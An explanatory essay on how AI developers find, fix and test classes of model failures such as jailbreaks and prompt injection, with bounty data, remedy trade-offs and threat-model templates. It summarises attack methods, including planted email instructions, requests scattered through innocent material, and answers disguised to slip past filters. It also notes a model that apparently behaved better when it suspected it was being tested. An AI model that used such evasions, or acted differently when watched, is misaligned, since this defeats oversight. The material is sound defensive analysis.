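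The query that found four more critical faults in Edge searches for code that gets the address of a block of memory, calls a function that might run a web page's JavaScript, and then uses the address. By then, the JavaScript may have released the memory. The engineers had the tool trace which functions could eventually lead to JavaScript, rather than listing them by name.

An attacker could exploit such a fault with countless web pages, but the query describes the programmer's mistake, so the engineer only has to search a finite amount of code. The query checks every line for the pattern it covers, though it will miss the same mistake written in a sufficiently different way.

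### What counts as a variant of a model failure

A model has no such code to search. An engineer who receives a jailbreak can write more prompts and see which of them work, but can never test every possible prompt. It also isn't obvious which prompts are variants of the original, because variants in software share a cause, and the cause of a jailbreak is usually unknown. Variants could include the same request in other words, the same disguise around a different request, or a new disguise that works for the same reason.

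In practice, researchers define the class by how the request is disguised and have another model produce examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, showed a model one successful jailbreak, asked it to summarise the approach, and had it write similar prompts for other harmful requests. They made 1,000 attempts for each type of jailbreak. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a more elaborate version at the security company Sangfor. Staff collect at least 30 examples of a new jailbreak, a model derives rewriting rules from them, and the system applies the rules to a stock of undisguised requests covering ten kinds of harm. It also applies them to harmless requests, so that the unusual form alone is not a sign of danger in the resulting data.

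These generated sets replace the code search, but a clean result proves less than a clean code search would. If a fix blocks all 1,000 generated variants, the failure rate on prompts from that generator is probably below 0.3%. But an attacker doesn't sample from that generator and can keep trying prompts until one works.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested how well LlamaGuard-8B, a classifier that screens prompts, catches harmful requests in new disguises. The classifier caught 72% of 100 plainly worded requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when the researchers put the same requests into three forms that were absent from its training. A company that tested only rewordings of the plain requests would have badly overestimated its protection.

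### Four remedies

A developer that wants to stop a whole class of model failures has roughly four options:

| Remedy | How it works | Cost to ordinary users | How the failure can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the surrounding system | Ordinary code denies the model a tool, a permission or some data | Some legitimate tasks no longer work | A developer adds a tool that offers another route |
| Train a classifier | A separate model blocks prompts or answers that resemble reported cases | It blocks some harmless requests | Attackers find a form it doesn't recognise |
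| Retrain the model | New examples or rewards change the model's own responses | The model may refuse harmless requests or get worse at other things | Training for the next version omits or outweighs the fix |
| Narrow the documented use | The developer stops presenting the model as suitable for a task | Careful users lose an approved use | The failure never went away |

### Limiting the surrounding system

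Limiting agents' tools can be very effective against prompt injection. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) first tested 22,899 planted instructions on a single agent, and 649 of them (2.8%) succeeded. The researchers then divided the tools between two agents, so that the one reading incoming material couldn't send email. Only 2 of the 649 attacks still worked, with no change to the model. When the second agent also received fixed fields such as sender, subject and summary instead of the original email, none worked.

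The ratio is probably somewhat too favourable. The researchers selected the 649 attacks because they had succeeded against the single agent, and a real attacker would write new ones to get past the pair. But much of the protection doesn't depend on how an attack is worded, because an agent without a sending tool can't send anything, whatever an email tells it to do. A newer model wouldn't change that. A planted instruction might still distort the summary, which is a smaller problem than leaking the mail.

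The same idea did much worse with a programming agent. *INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent, a control that checks each command against a list of actions the user's task should require. Progent cut the agent's usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. A second control, modeled on a design called CaMeL, reduced usefulness less but hardly changed how often attacks succeeded. The researchers had to adapt both controls to an agent that writes free-form commands, and they limit their conclusions to these adapted versions.

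The two results are compatible. An agent can summarise email without being able to send it, so the missing tool hardly limits its work. A programming agent has to read unfamiliar files and then run commands based on what it finds, so any list strict enough to stop attacks would probably also block real work.

*Twin Agent* (2026) tries a compromise for such cases. One agent explores the untrusted material and may pass only short hints to a second agent, which can act. A larger hint allowance makes the pair more useful but less secure, so a developer can choose the balance. Across three benchmarks, the design kept much of the original agent's usefulness and substantially reduced successful attacks. It has no formal guarantee, because a short hint can still carry a bad instruction.

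These limits all stop harmful actions, but they do little about a jailbreak that gets a model to write dangerous instructions, because the harm comes from the answer itself and there is no tool to take away.

### Training a classifier on reported examples

For harmful answers, the quickest fix is usually a classifier. Peng and colleagues retrained a prompt-screening classifier on one example of each of six types of jailbreak, plus generated variants of each example. Attacks of the same types then succeeded 99.6% less often, and success fell by 93.6% on altered versions of each type that had been kept out of the training data. Without the generated variants, about 12% of attacks across both test sets still got through, compared with 1.3% with the full set of variants.

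The researchers also tried matching text patterns, as a spam filter might. The patterns blocked the original attack types well but lost much more of their effect on the altered versions. Filtering out quotation marks to prevent SQL injection has the same weakness.

That was a laboratory test from 2024 with attacks that didn't respond to the defence. Sangfor has used a similar process on live traffic since April 2026. Ming and colleagues, some of whom work at Sangfor, report that the company's classifier adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human effort. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. On six of the new threats, the updated classifier beat fixed ones up to five times its size, and kept its general ability to screen prompts.

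When customers reported that the classifier missed requests for help with gambling, Ming and colleagues included harmful requests in the new training data and took care to add legitimate ones on the same subject, such as requests for material that discourages gambling. Without the legitimate requests, a classifier could do well in training by blocking everything about gambling. For the same reason, a detection rate is hard to interpret by itself. *DARWIN* (2026) reports that a classifier trained continuously against an evolving attacker caught 95.0% of unsafe content on average across nine benchmarks, but a classifier that blocked every request would catch 100%.

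Anthropic has reported both sides of this trade-off. It says that in 2025 its first Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%, but also stopped a variety of attacks that were not in their training data. Later testing found two further classes of attack that worked. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through innocent-looking material, and others got the model to disguise its answer so that a filter reading only the answer would miss it.

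Anthropic's response resembled a software redesign. Its old system screened prompts and answers separately. The new one evaluated each answer together with the conversation that produced it, and Anthropic found that its existing prompt classifier could do this without special training. Changing the classifier's input therefore addressed two classes of attack at once.

It is less certain how much it helped. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. If both systems were equally weak, there would still be about a 25% chance that two or fewer of the 15 would be found in the new system. The new system also used a larger model to read the answers, which may account for part of any improvement.

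The version Anthropic tested on a month of real traffic ending in January 2026 flagged 0.05% of requests, many of them presumably harmless. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it, made 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. Serious vulnerabilities are so rare in these tests that a system no better than the old one would produce this result by chance about 15% of the time.

A bounty that nobody wins is also weak evidence that the system can't be broken. For an intermediate version, no participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight test questions in nearly full detail, but experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools. Some attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two that got past the older classifiers cut a Claude model's accuracy on a hard science test from 74% to 49% and 32%.

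A classifier that is separate from the model can stay in place when the model changes. Part of Anthropic's newer system screens with very little compute by reading the internal activity of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the company would need to retrain and retest that part for each new model.

### Retraining the model or narrowing its use

Of the four remedies, only retraining is meant to change the behaviour itself. In the programming-agent tests, *INFUSE* measured a security improvement from only one of the defences it added, a set of Llama models called Meta-SecAlign with extra training to resist injected instructions. General safety training also seems to help. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* credits it for the 97.2% of planted instructions that failed before the researchers added any defence.

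It is harder to show that retraining has fixed a class. Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, behaved better in simulations, but perhaps partly because it suspected it was being tested. *JPU* (2026) observes that most defences trained into a model are static and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. A developer can update them, but updating a large model costs much more than updating a small classifier, and every change can affect unrelated behaviour.

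Retraining can cause wrongful refusals for the same reason a classifier can. A model that sees only harmful examples about a subject may learn to avoid the subject. Sangfor's paired requests would be a sensible precaution here too. The developer should measure refusals of harmless requests on subjects close to the reported failure, before and after the update, because an average over all traffic could hide a large increase among, say, chemistry students.

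A flaw is most likely to return after this remedy. A patch to a program normally stays in the code until someone removes it, but a fix to a model's behaviour can weaken when a later round of training rewards something else. The developer should therefore rerun the reported prompts on each new version and keep the training examples for later rounds.

Narrowing the documented use takes little work and nominally covers every possible variant, but it doesn't change the system's answers, as with the DEF CON panel's warning about professional advice. It helps when a buyer reads the document and chooses another tool, or when a developer enforces the narrower use in code. For example, a travel company could combine a narrower documented use with a limit on the system by letting its chatbot choose only from approved answers about bookings.

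### How quickly jailbreaks can be fixed

Google and its critics disagree about how long such repairs take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the company's view that content problems require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) also say the necessary fix is "long-term, model-wide safety training". Barton-Cooper and Gleave respond that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. They appear to mean work like *Rapid Response*.

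Google and its critics disagree partly about which remedy to use. Google is describing retraining, which is slow, and its critics are describing something closer to a classifier, which Sangfor can update in a day. On speed, the evidence favours Barton-Cooper and Gleave, at least for jailbreaks, but not for every content problem. Google's timescale is much more plausible for false citations and bias. A classifier trained on a few invented court cases couldn't recognise the next one, because a false citation looks just like a real one until someone checks it, and bias may show only across thousands of answers.

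"Block" is also too strong a word for the measured results. Suppose an attack works half the time and a new classifier reduces its success by 93.6%, the figure for altered versions in *Rapid Response*. The attack now works 3.2% of the time, so an attacker who can keep trying needs about 31 attempts on average. That is a serious obstacle if the company suspends accounts after repeated attempts or if the attacker needs help with a hundred steps, but a small one if a single answer is enough. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate where one harmful output can directly cause great damage, and weapons are among the cases that most worry Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

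Blocking one class also leaves the others open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Dealing with these might take a developer a week if they exploit the same few weaknesses, but could take months if they don't, and the developer can't tell which is true from the number of working prompts.

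Anthropic trained a classifier against the technique reported for Fable 5 in less than three weeks, but the redesign that let its classifiers judge answers in context came a year after the original system. A developer can therefore promise to act quickly on a reported jailbreak, but not yet to prevent further reports of the same kind.

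## Turning report counts into threat models and tests

A developer can't work on every class of failure at once, and the number of reports in each class looks like a good guide to where to start. But that number is the product of three quantities, and only the first depends directly on how the system behaves:

```
accepted reports = failures found per hour × hours of search × share accepted
```

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads email and answers legal questions. The company sorts a year of reports into classes. In class A, planted text makes the assistant leak part of a conversation. In class B, the assistant sends an email that its owner never approved. Class C is invented court cases, which the company's bounty doesn't accept. The company has asked its reporters how long they searched, and has used complaints and a sample of conversations to estimate the harm.

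| | A: leaked conversations | B: unapproved emails | C: invented cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted reports | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Hours of search | 900 | 20 | 0 |
| Reports per hour | 0.1 | 0.5 | Unknown |
| Harmful failures per month | 40 | 5 | 100 |
| Average harm | $100 | $2,000 | $300 |
| Expected harm per month | $4,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |

Class A has the most reports and class C the fewest. B ranks above A in reports per hour, and C has no rank on that measure. Ranking the classes by expected harm reverses the order of the raw counts, so a company that relied on raw counts would spend the most on A, the class with the lowest expected harm.

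The count of zero for class C is not evidence of safety, because nobody had a reason to look for such cases. If people had searched for 300 hours without finding anything, the company could be fairly confident that finding a case takes more than 100 hours on average.

Class B's higher rate is unlikely to be due to chance, since at A's rate 20 hours would produce only two reports on average. But the first hours of a search usually turn up the easiest failures, so B's rate will probably fall as people keep looking. It would be fairer to compare it with the rate from the first 20 hours spent on A.

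Differences in acceptance rates can also change the comparison. Suppose the company accepted 90% of the reports about A but only 25% of those about B, because it required stronger proof for B. If the rejected reports also described real failures, hunters found 100 failures in class A and 40 in class B. The rates are then 0.11 per hour for A and 2 per hour for B, so B's rate is 18 times A's instead of five times.

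Most companies would struggle to fill in the second row of the table, because the reports they receive don't record the hours worked. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends that people who find vulnerabilities with AI also publish the number of runs, the cost of the failed runs, and the number of candidates left after removing duplicates. For AI tools, attempts or computing costs are a better measure of effort than hours. A company that hosts its own model can count the prompts that registered hunters send, which a vendor of downloadable software can't do.

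### Where bug hunters look

Hunters decide what to search, often for reasons that have little to do with how common a failure is. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023), 159 hunters rated what matters when they choose a programme. Scope ranked first, ahead of rewards, and familiarity with the technology was also important. A hunter who joins an AI bounty after years of testing websites will probably start with website flaws, which may be one reason path traversal topped the huntr list.

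Some of the 24 hunters the researchers interviewed also said that once a company publishes a report, others start "trying to score the same issue on different programs". A sudden rise in reports of one class may therefore mean only that hunters are copying a good published example.

Google's records give unusually good evidence about the effect of rewards. In July 2024, the company raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards in the lowest tier unchanged. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Flaws with exceptionally good reports rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and the mix shifted towards the top tier and away from a middle one. There was no significant change in two Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same.

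The total also rose by 37%, although tests for a sudden jump in July were inconclusive. Other events could have contributed, but Google's software probably did not change so abruptly. Someone who saw the counts but didn't know about the new prices might have concluded that Google's most important services had become less secure.

Attackers may focus on different parts of a program than bug hunters do. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) analyzes about 31,000 valid reports on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser. In Firefox, outside hunters rarely reported on the component with the largest number of exploited vulnerabilities. The details are uncertain because the researchers could identify only 18 exploited vulnerabilities in Firefox and 37 in Chromium. They had far more data on outside hunters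 and the companies' own staff, and these two groups clearly found different types of flaw.

### Which reports survive review

Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes how the company, which makes search and security software, uses an AI agent to review bounty reports before a person decides. Elastic accepts under 10% of reports in some categories and over 50% in others. Many of the rejections are justified. For example, Elastic's products are open source, so a report that outsiders can read the source code doesn't describe a flaw.

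The agent uses these rates to require stronger evidence in categories where Elastic has accepted few reports. Elastic found that this improved accuracy more than any other change. It is a sensible way to judge a single report, but it could distort a threat model because new reports in those categories are less likely to be accepted. Elastic wants to feed new decisions back into the rates automatically but doesn't yet. If it does, a category's count could stay low partly because few of its reports were accepted in the past.

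Who submits a report may also affect its outcome. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,942 disclosed reports from HackerOne and looked for nearly identical pairs with different outcomes. Reporters with better reputations tended to get the better result. Some may have supplied better evidence that a text comparison would miss, such as a video, but reviewers may also have given them the benefit of the doubt.

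These disclosed reports are a poor sample of what hunters submit. Companies had accepted 8,542 of them, or 86%, whereas Elastic's agent recommends rejecting about 70% of the reports it reviews. Ten organisations account for 38% of the collection, so its ranking of weaknesses partly reflects what those ten run. Public records also omit flaws that developers fix without announcing them. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes these unannounced fixes as a substantial fraction of real repairs, and an AI company can likewise retrain a model without announcing it.

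### How AI-written reports change the count

AI has made it much easier to find flaws and write reports about them. Elastic received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 together. Its products can't have become several times worse in six months, so nearly all of the increase must be due to easier searching and writing.

The open-source project curl, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, had the same problem earlier. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that rewards would stop on January 31. By then, fewer than 5% of reports described real vulnerabilities. Some AI-written reports cited nonexistent functions and crashes that never happened.

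Invented reports are no longer the main difficulty. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that curl was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate, although it no longer paid for them, and that 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he wrote that invented reports had practically disappeared by October and that every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI. He wrote in his weekly email of October 24, 2026 that about ten reports arrived each day during one stretch that month.

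The project then changed its rules. Since October 26, reporters have had to submit less serious vulnerabilities publicly so that more people can help with them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). The maintainers have also become stricter about what they call a vulnerability. In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Some of the 36 would presumably have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

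A graph of curl's vulnerabilities for 2026 would therefore reflect the end of payments, better tools and a stricter definition. Readers could learn very little from it about whether the programmers were making more mistakes.

AI also changes which flaws people report. In *Copilot or Culprit?*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. The share with visible AI involvement rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. That is far below curl's 100%, but Liu and colleagues counted all kinds of bug reports, and Stenberg says the flood at curl has been only in vulnerability reports.

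Of the bugs AI found, 52% were found by reading source code and only 14% came up in normal use. For reports without known AI involvement, the figures were 6% and 66%. Stenberg has noticed the same thing at curl, where AI tends to find problems no user ever ran into.

Bug-finding tools will probably inflate the counts of ordinary software flaws in AI products, since they can read the code around a model but have to find jailbreaks by trying prompts. A company might then see the share of jailbreaks in its reports fall and wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

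Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in validity between AI-involved reports and others after adjusting for project and date. The validity rate was about 11 percentage points lower for reports of bugs that AI had discovered, but maintainers hadn't reached a clear verdict on 62% of those reports. A company that counts only confirmed reports will miss this backlog, so it should publish the number of reports still pending alongside the number accepted.

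### Estimating what nobody has found

Companies usually treat duplicate reports as a nuisance, but they contain information about how many flaws remain. Suppose two independent groups search the same product. The first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 are in both lists. The first group found 12 of the second group's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all flaws, its 40 flaws imply a total of 100:

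```
40 × 30 / 12 = 100
```

Together the groups found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain. Ecologists use this method to count fish in a lake, and software engineers have long used it to estimate the defects left after an inspection. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on a computer-checked proof, gives a version that is less biased for small samples:

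```
(40 + 1) × (30 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 97
```

The uncertainty is large even if every assumption holds. An approximate 95% interval runs from 65 to 129 flaws.

The first assumption is that the product doesn't change between the searches. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a way to arrange this, in which one team reviews the code and leaves the flaws unfixed to see whether a second team finds them too. In a live bounty, the company fixes flaws as reports arrive, so later searchers can't find them again.

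The groups must also search independently. If one specialises in images and the other in text, they will have few findings in common and the estimate will be too high. The estimate will be too low if both copy the same published attacks, because their findings will overlap too much. AI increases this overlap because hunters who run the same tools get the same results. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, lists this as a cause of duplicate reports at curl.

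An event at curl in August illustrates the danger. Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos couldn't find any more vulnerabilities in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that the security company AISLE then ran its own system, which led to six new CVEs. AISLE was advertising its product, but it is still true that two searches can both miss vulnerabilities because they have the same blind spots.

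A third assumption is that every flaw is equally easy to find. Atefi and colleagues found that rediscovery rates varied by type of flaw, and that duplicates clustered in the first days after a report. They infer that a limited pool of flaws is easy to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time. Suppose a product has 20 easy flaws and 250 hard ones. Each group has a 75% chance of finding any given easy flaw. For a hard flaw, the chance is 10% for the first group and 6% for the second. On average, the groups would still find 40 and 30 flaws, with about 13 in common. The formula would put the total at about 94, but the product has 270.

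These errors matter most when a company uses the estimate to decide when to stop looking. *Crowdtesting* (2018) tests rules that end a search once the estimated total equals the number already found. When many hunters use the same few AI tools, such a rule could end the search much too early.

Finally, someone has to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for fuzzing partly because it often isn't obvious whether two crashes have the same cause. For a model, this problem is much worse. Suppose two groups submit 40 and 30 successful jailbreak prompts, and the company tries different ways of merging them:

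| Prompts count as one flaw if they share | Group 1 | Group 2 | In common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 40 | 30 | 0 | No finite answer |
| Disguise and forbidden subject | 24 | 20 | 6 | 80 |
| Disguise | 9 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| The safeguard they got past | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 70 prompts are the same in every row, so the company could report that it has found nearly everything or almost nothing, depending on how it merges them.

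The best rule is probably to merge prompts that the same repair stops, much as the CVE Program does with vulnerabilities. The total still depends on the repair, because a narrow classifier might stop one disguise at a time, while removing a tool might stop all of them. An estimate from duplicates is therefore meaningful for a model only if the company states its merging rule. It is safer to use the estimate to compare two rounds of testing under the same rule than to predict how many flaws remain.

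### Writing the threat-model entry

Once a company decides that a class matters, it needs to write the class down in a form that engineers can test. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) gives a description of each threat to AI systems, along with examples, countermeasures, a parallel in traditional security and usually a severity. For example, it rates an altered input that makes a model give the answer an attacker wants as critical, and compares it to a remote elevation of privilege because the attacker now controls the model.

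The guidance also moves the trust boundary. Engineers should assume that an attacker may have compromised the training data or its supplier, and should include the stores that hold the data in the threat model. A data flow diagram that begins with the user's prompt would omit all of these.

Its age is a drawback. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) also wrote a companion table for sorting incoming reports, and none of its nine threats is called prompt injection. The closest is probably "neural net reprogramming", in which a crafted query makes a system do something its creator didn't intend. The table covers only deliberate attacks, so it also leaves out failures such as invented court cases. Bug reports are useful for updating a list like this because they can reveal a class that didn't exist when the team wrote it.

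An entry for class B, the unapproved emails, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset | The owner's private mail |
| Actor | Anyone who can email the owner |
| Route | The assistant reads a planted instruction and sends mail to a stranger |
| Safeguard | Ordinary code holds the message until the owner approves it, and the model can't change that setting |
| Evidence | 10 accepted reports from 20 hours of search |
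| Test inputs | 600 planted instructions that nobody used in training, plus ordinary requests to send mail |
| Acceptable failure rate | The model tries to send in under 0.5% of attacks, and no message leaves without approval |
| Next test | Before any change of model, prompt or tools, and at least every three months |

The first four rows would suit ordinary software. The last three matter more for a model, which behaves less predictably. The actor row should also allow for cases with no attacker, since the model could email the wrong person by mistake, and the same safeguard would stop that email.

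The entry has two acceptable rates because a single one would be hard to test. Suppose strangers plant 10,000 such instructions a month and the company will tolerate one leak a month. The acceptable failure rate is 0.01%, and the company would need about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the real rate is no higher. Rewording a few hundred reported prompts to reach that number wouldn't work, because the variants aren't independent.

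With the approval step in ordinary code, the company can check much of the safeguard by reading the code and testing a modest number of cases. The 600 instructions then measure how often the model tries to send the mail, which is less critical. If none of them gets the model to try, a rate below 0.5% is plausible. At that rate, the approval step would still have to stop up to 50 attempts a month, and an owner who sees many approval requests may start to approve them without reading.

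### Turning old reports into a test

The reports themselves are good material for tests, but a developer that trains on them can't also use the same ones to measure success. Holding back every prompt that uses a particular disguise, or training on reports from before a certain date and testing on later ones, is better than splitting the prompts at random. In a random split, nine versions of a reported prompt might go into training and the tenth into the test, and the model may pass because it has seen nearly the same prompt before. Testing on later reports is closer to what the safeguard will face after release.

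Elastic has published a detailed example of building a test from outside reports, although the test is for its AI reviewer and not for a product that hunters attacked. The company ran the reviewer on a sample of 300 from over 3,300 past reports with known outcomes, studied every mistake, added rules and tried again. After five rounds, the reviewer's agreement with the human decisions had risen from 75% to 84%.

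The agent then made errors on the full collection that had not appeared on the sample. It accepted too many injection reports and was too sceptical about cross-site scripting, because the sample contained too few reports in some categories. A developer that tests a model on a few hundred reported prompts should expect similar errors, and should check the failure rate in each class as well as the average.

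Elastic reports that its agent agreed with people's decisions on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes. Elastic tuned its rules on the full collection, so these reports may not have been an independent test, and it acknowledges that performance on new reports is what matters. A high agreement rate can also make an agent look better than it is when most reports are rejected. If people had rejected 70% of the 764, an agent that rejected everything would have agreed with them 70% of the time.

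Elastic also wrote a threat model for the agent, because every report the agent reads comes from a stranger who might want to manipulate it. The most likely attack is a report containing instructions to raise the severity or approve a payment. The main safeguard is that the agent can't act outside its own environment. It writes an assessment, a separate program posts that as an internal comment, and a person makes every decision. The agent also never holds the key to Elastic's HackerOne account. The threat model covers asset, actor, route and safeguard very well, but the published table lacks an acceptable failure rate for each threat. Elastic could easily add a test set of fake reports containing planted instructions.

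Any test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers adjust the system each time it fails a held-back prompt, they gradually fit it to those prompts, even if the prompts never enter the training data. New reports can supply replacement prompts, so they are useful even in a class that the company already understands well.

### Covering what reports miss

The company has no class C reports to turn into a test, and counting more accurately won't help. It needs other sources, each of which can supply a number missing from the bounty data.

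Incidents show which failures have hurt someone. Marshall and colleagues advise teams to collect news stories about attacks on similar products and ask what the same attack would do to theirs. A company can do this for failures without an attacker too, which is important because the incidents that reach the press look very different from the reports that most bounties accept. But incidents come too late for the worst risks, so a threat model should include weapons before any chemical attack has happened.

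Usage monitoring can measure how often a failure happens among ordinary customers. Marshall and colleagues ask how a team would know its outputs were wrong if no errors were reported. To estimate how often legal answers cite invented court cases, the company could look up every citation in a random sample of 2,000 such answers. If 20 answers contained an invented case, the failure rate would be about 1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.5%. Hunters' interests and reputations would not affect the result. But the company would need a lawful way to read customers' conversations, and a sample of this size would probably miss a rare attack.

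In planned testing, the company decides how much effort testers spend on each class. It could give them 50 hours on each of the three classes, with the same tools and standard of proof, so that the counts would be comparable. The testers should include both staff and outsiders, because staff may share assumptions with the people who built the system, and Atefi and colleagues found that insiders and outsiders discover different flaws.

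A company can also direct its bounty towards a neglected class by accepting reports of it and paying more for them, as Google did with its most sensitive services. It should record the date of the change, or analysts may later mistake the extra reports for a new weakness in the product.
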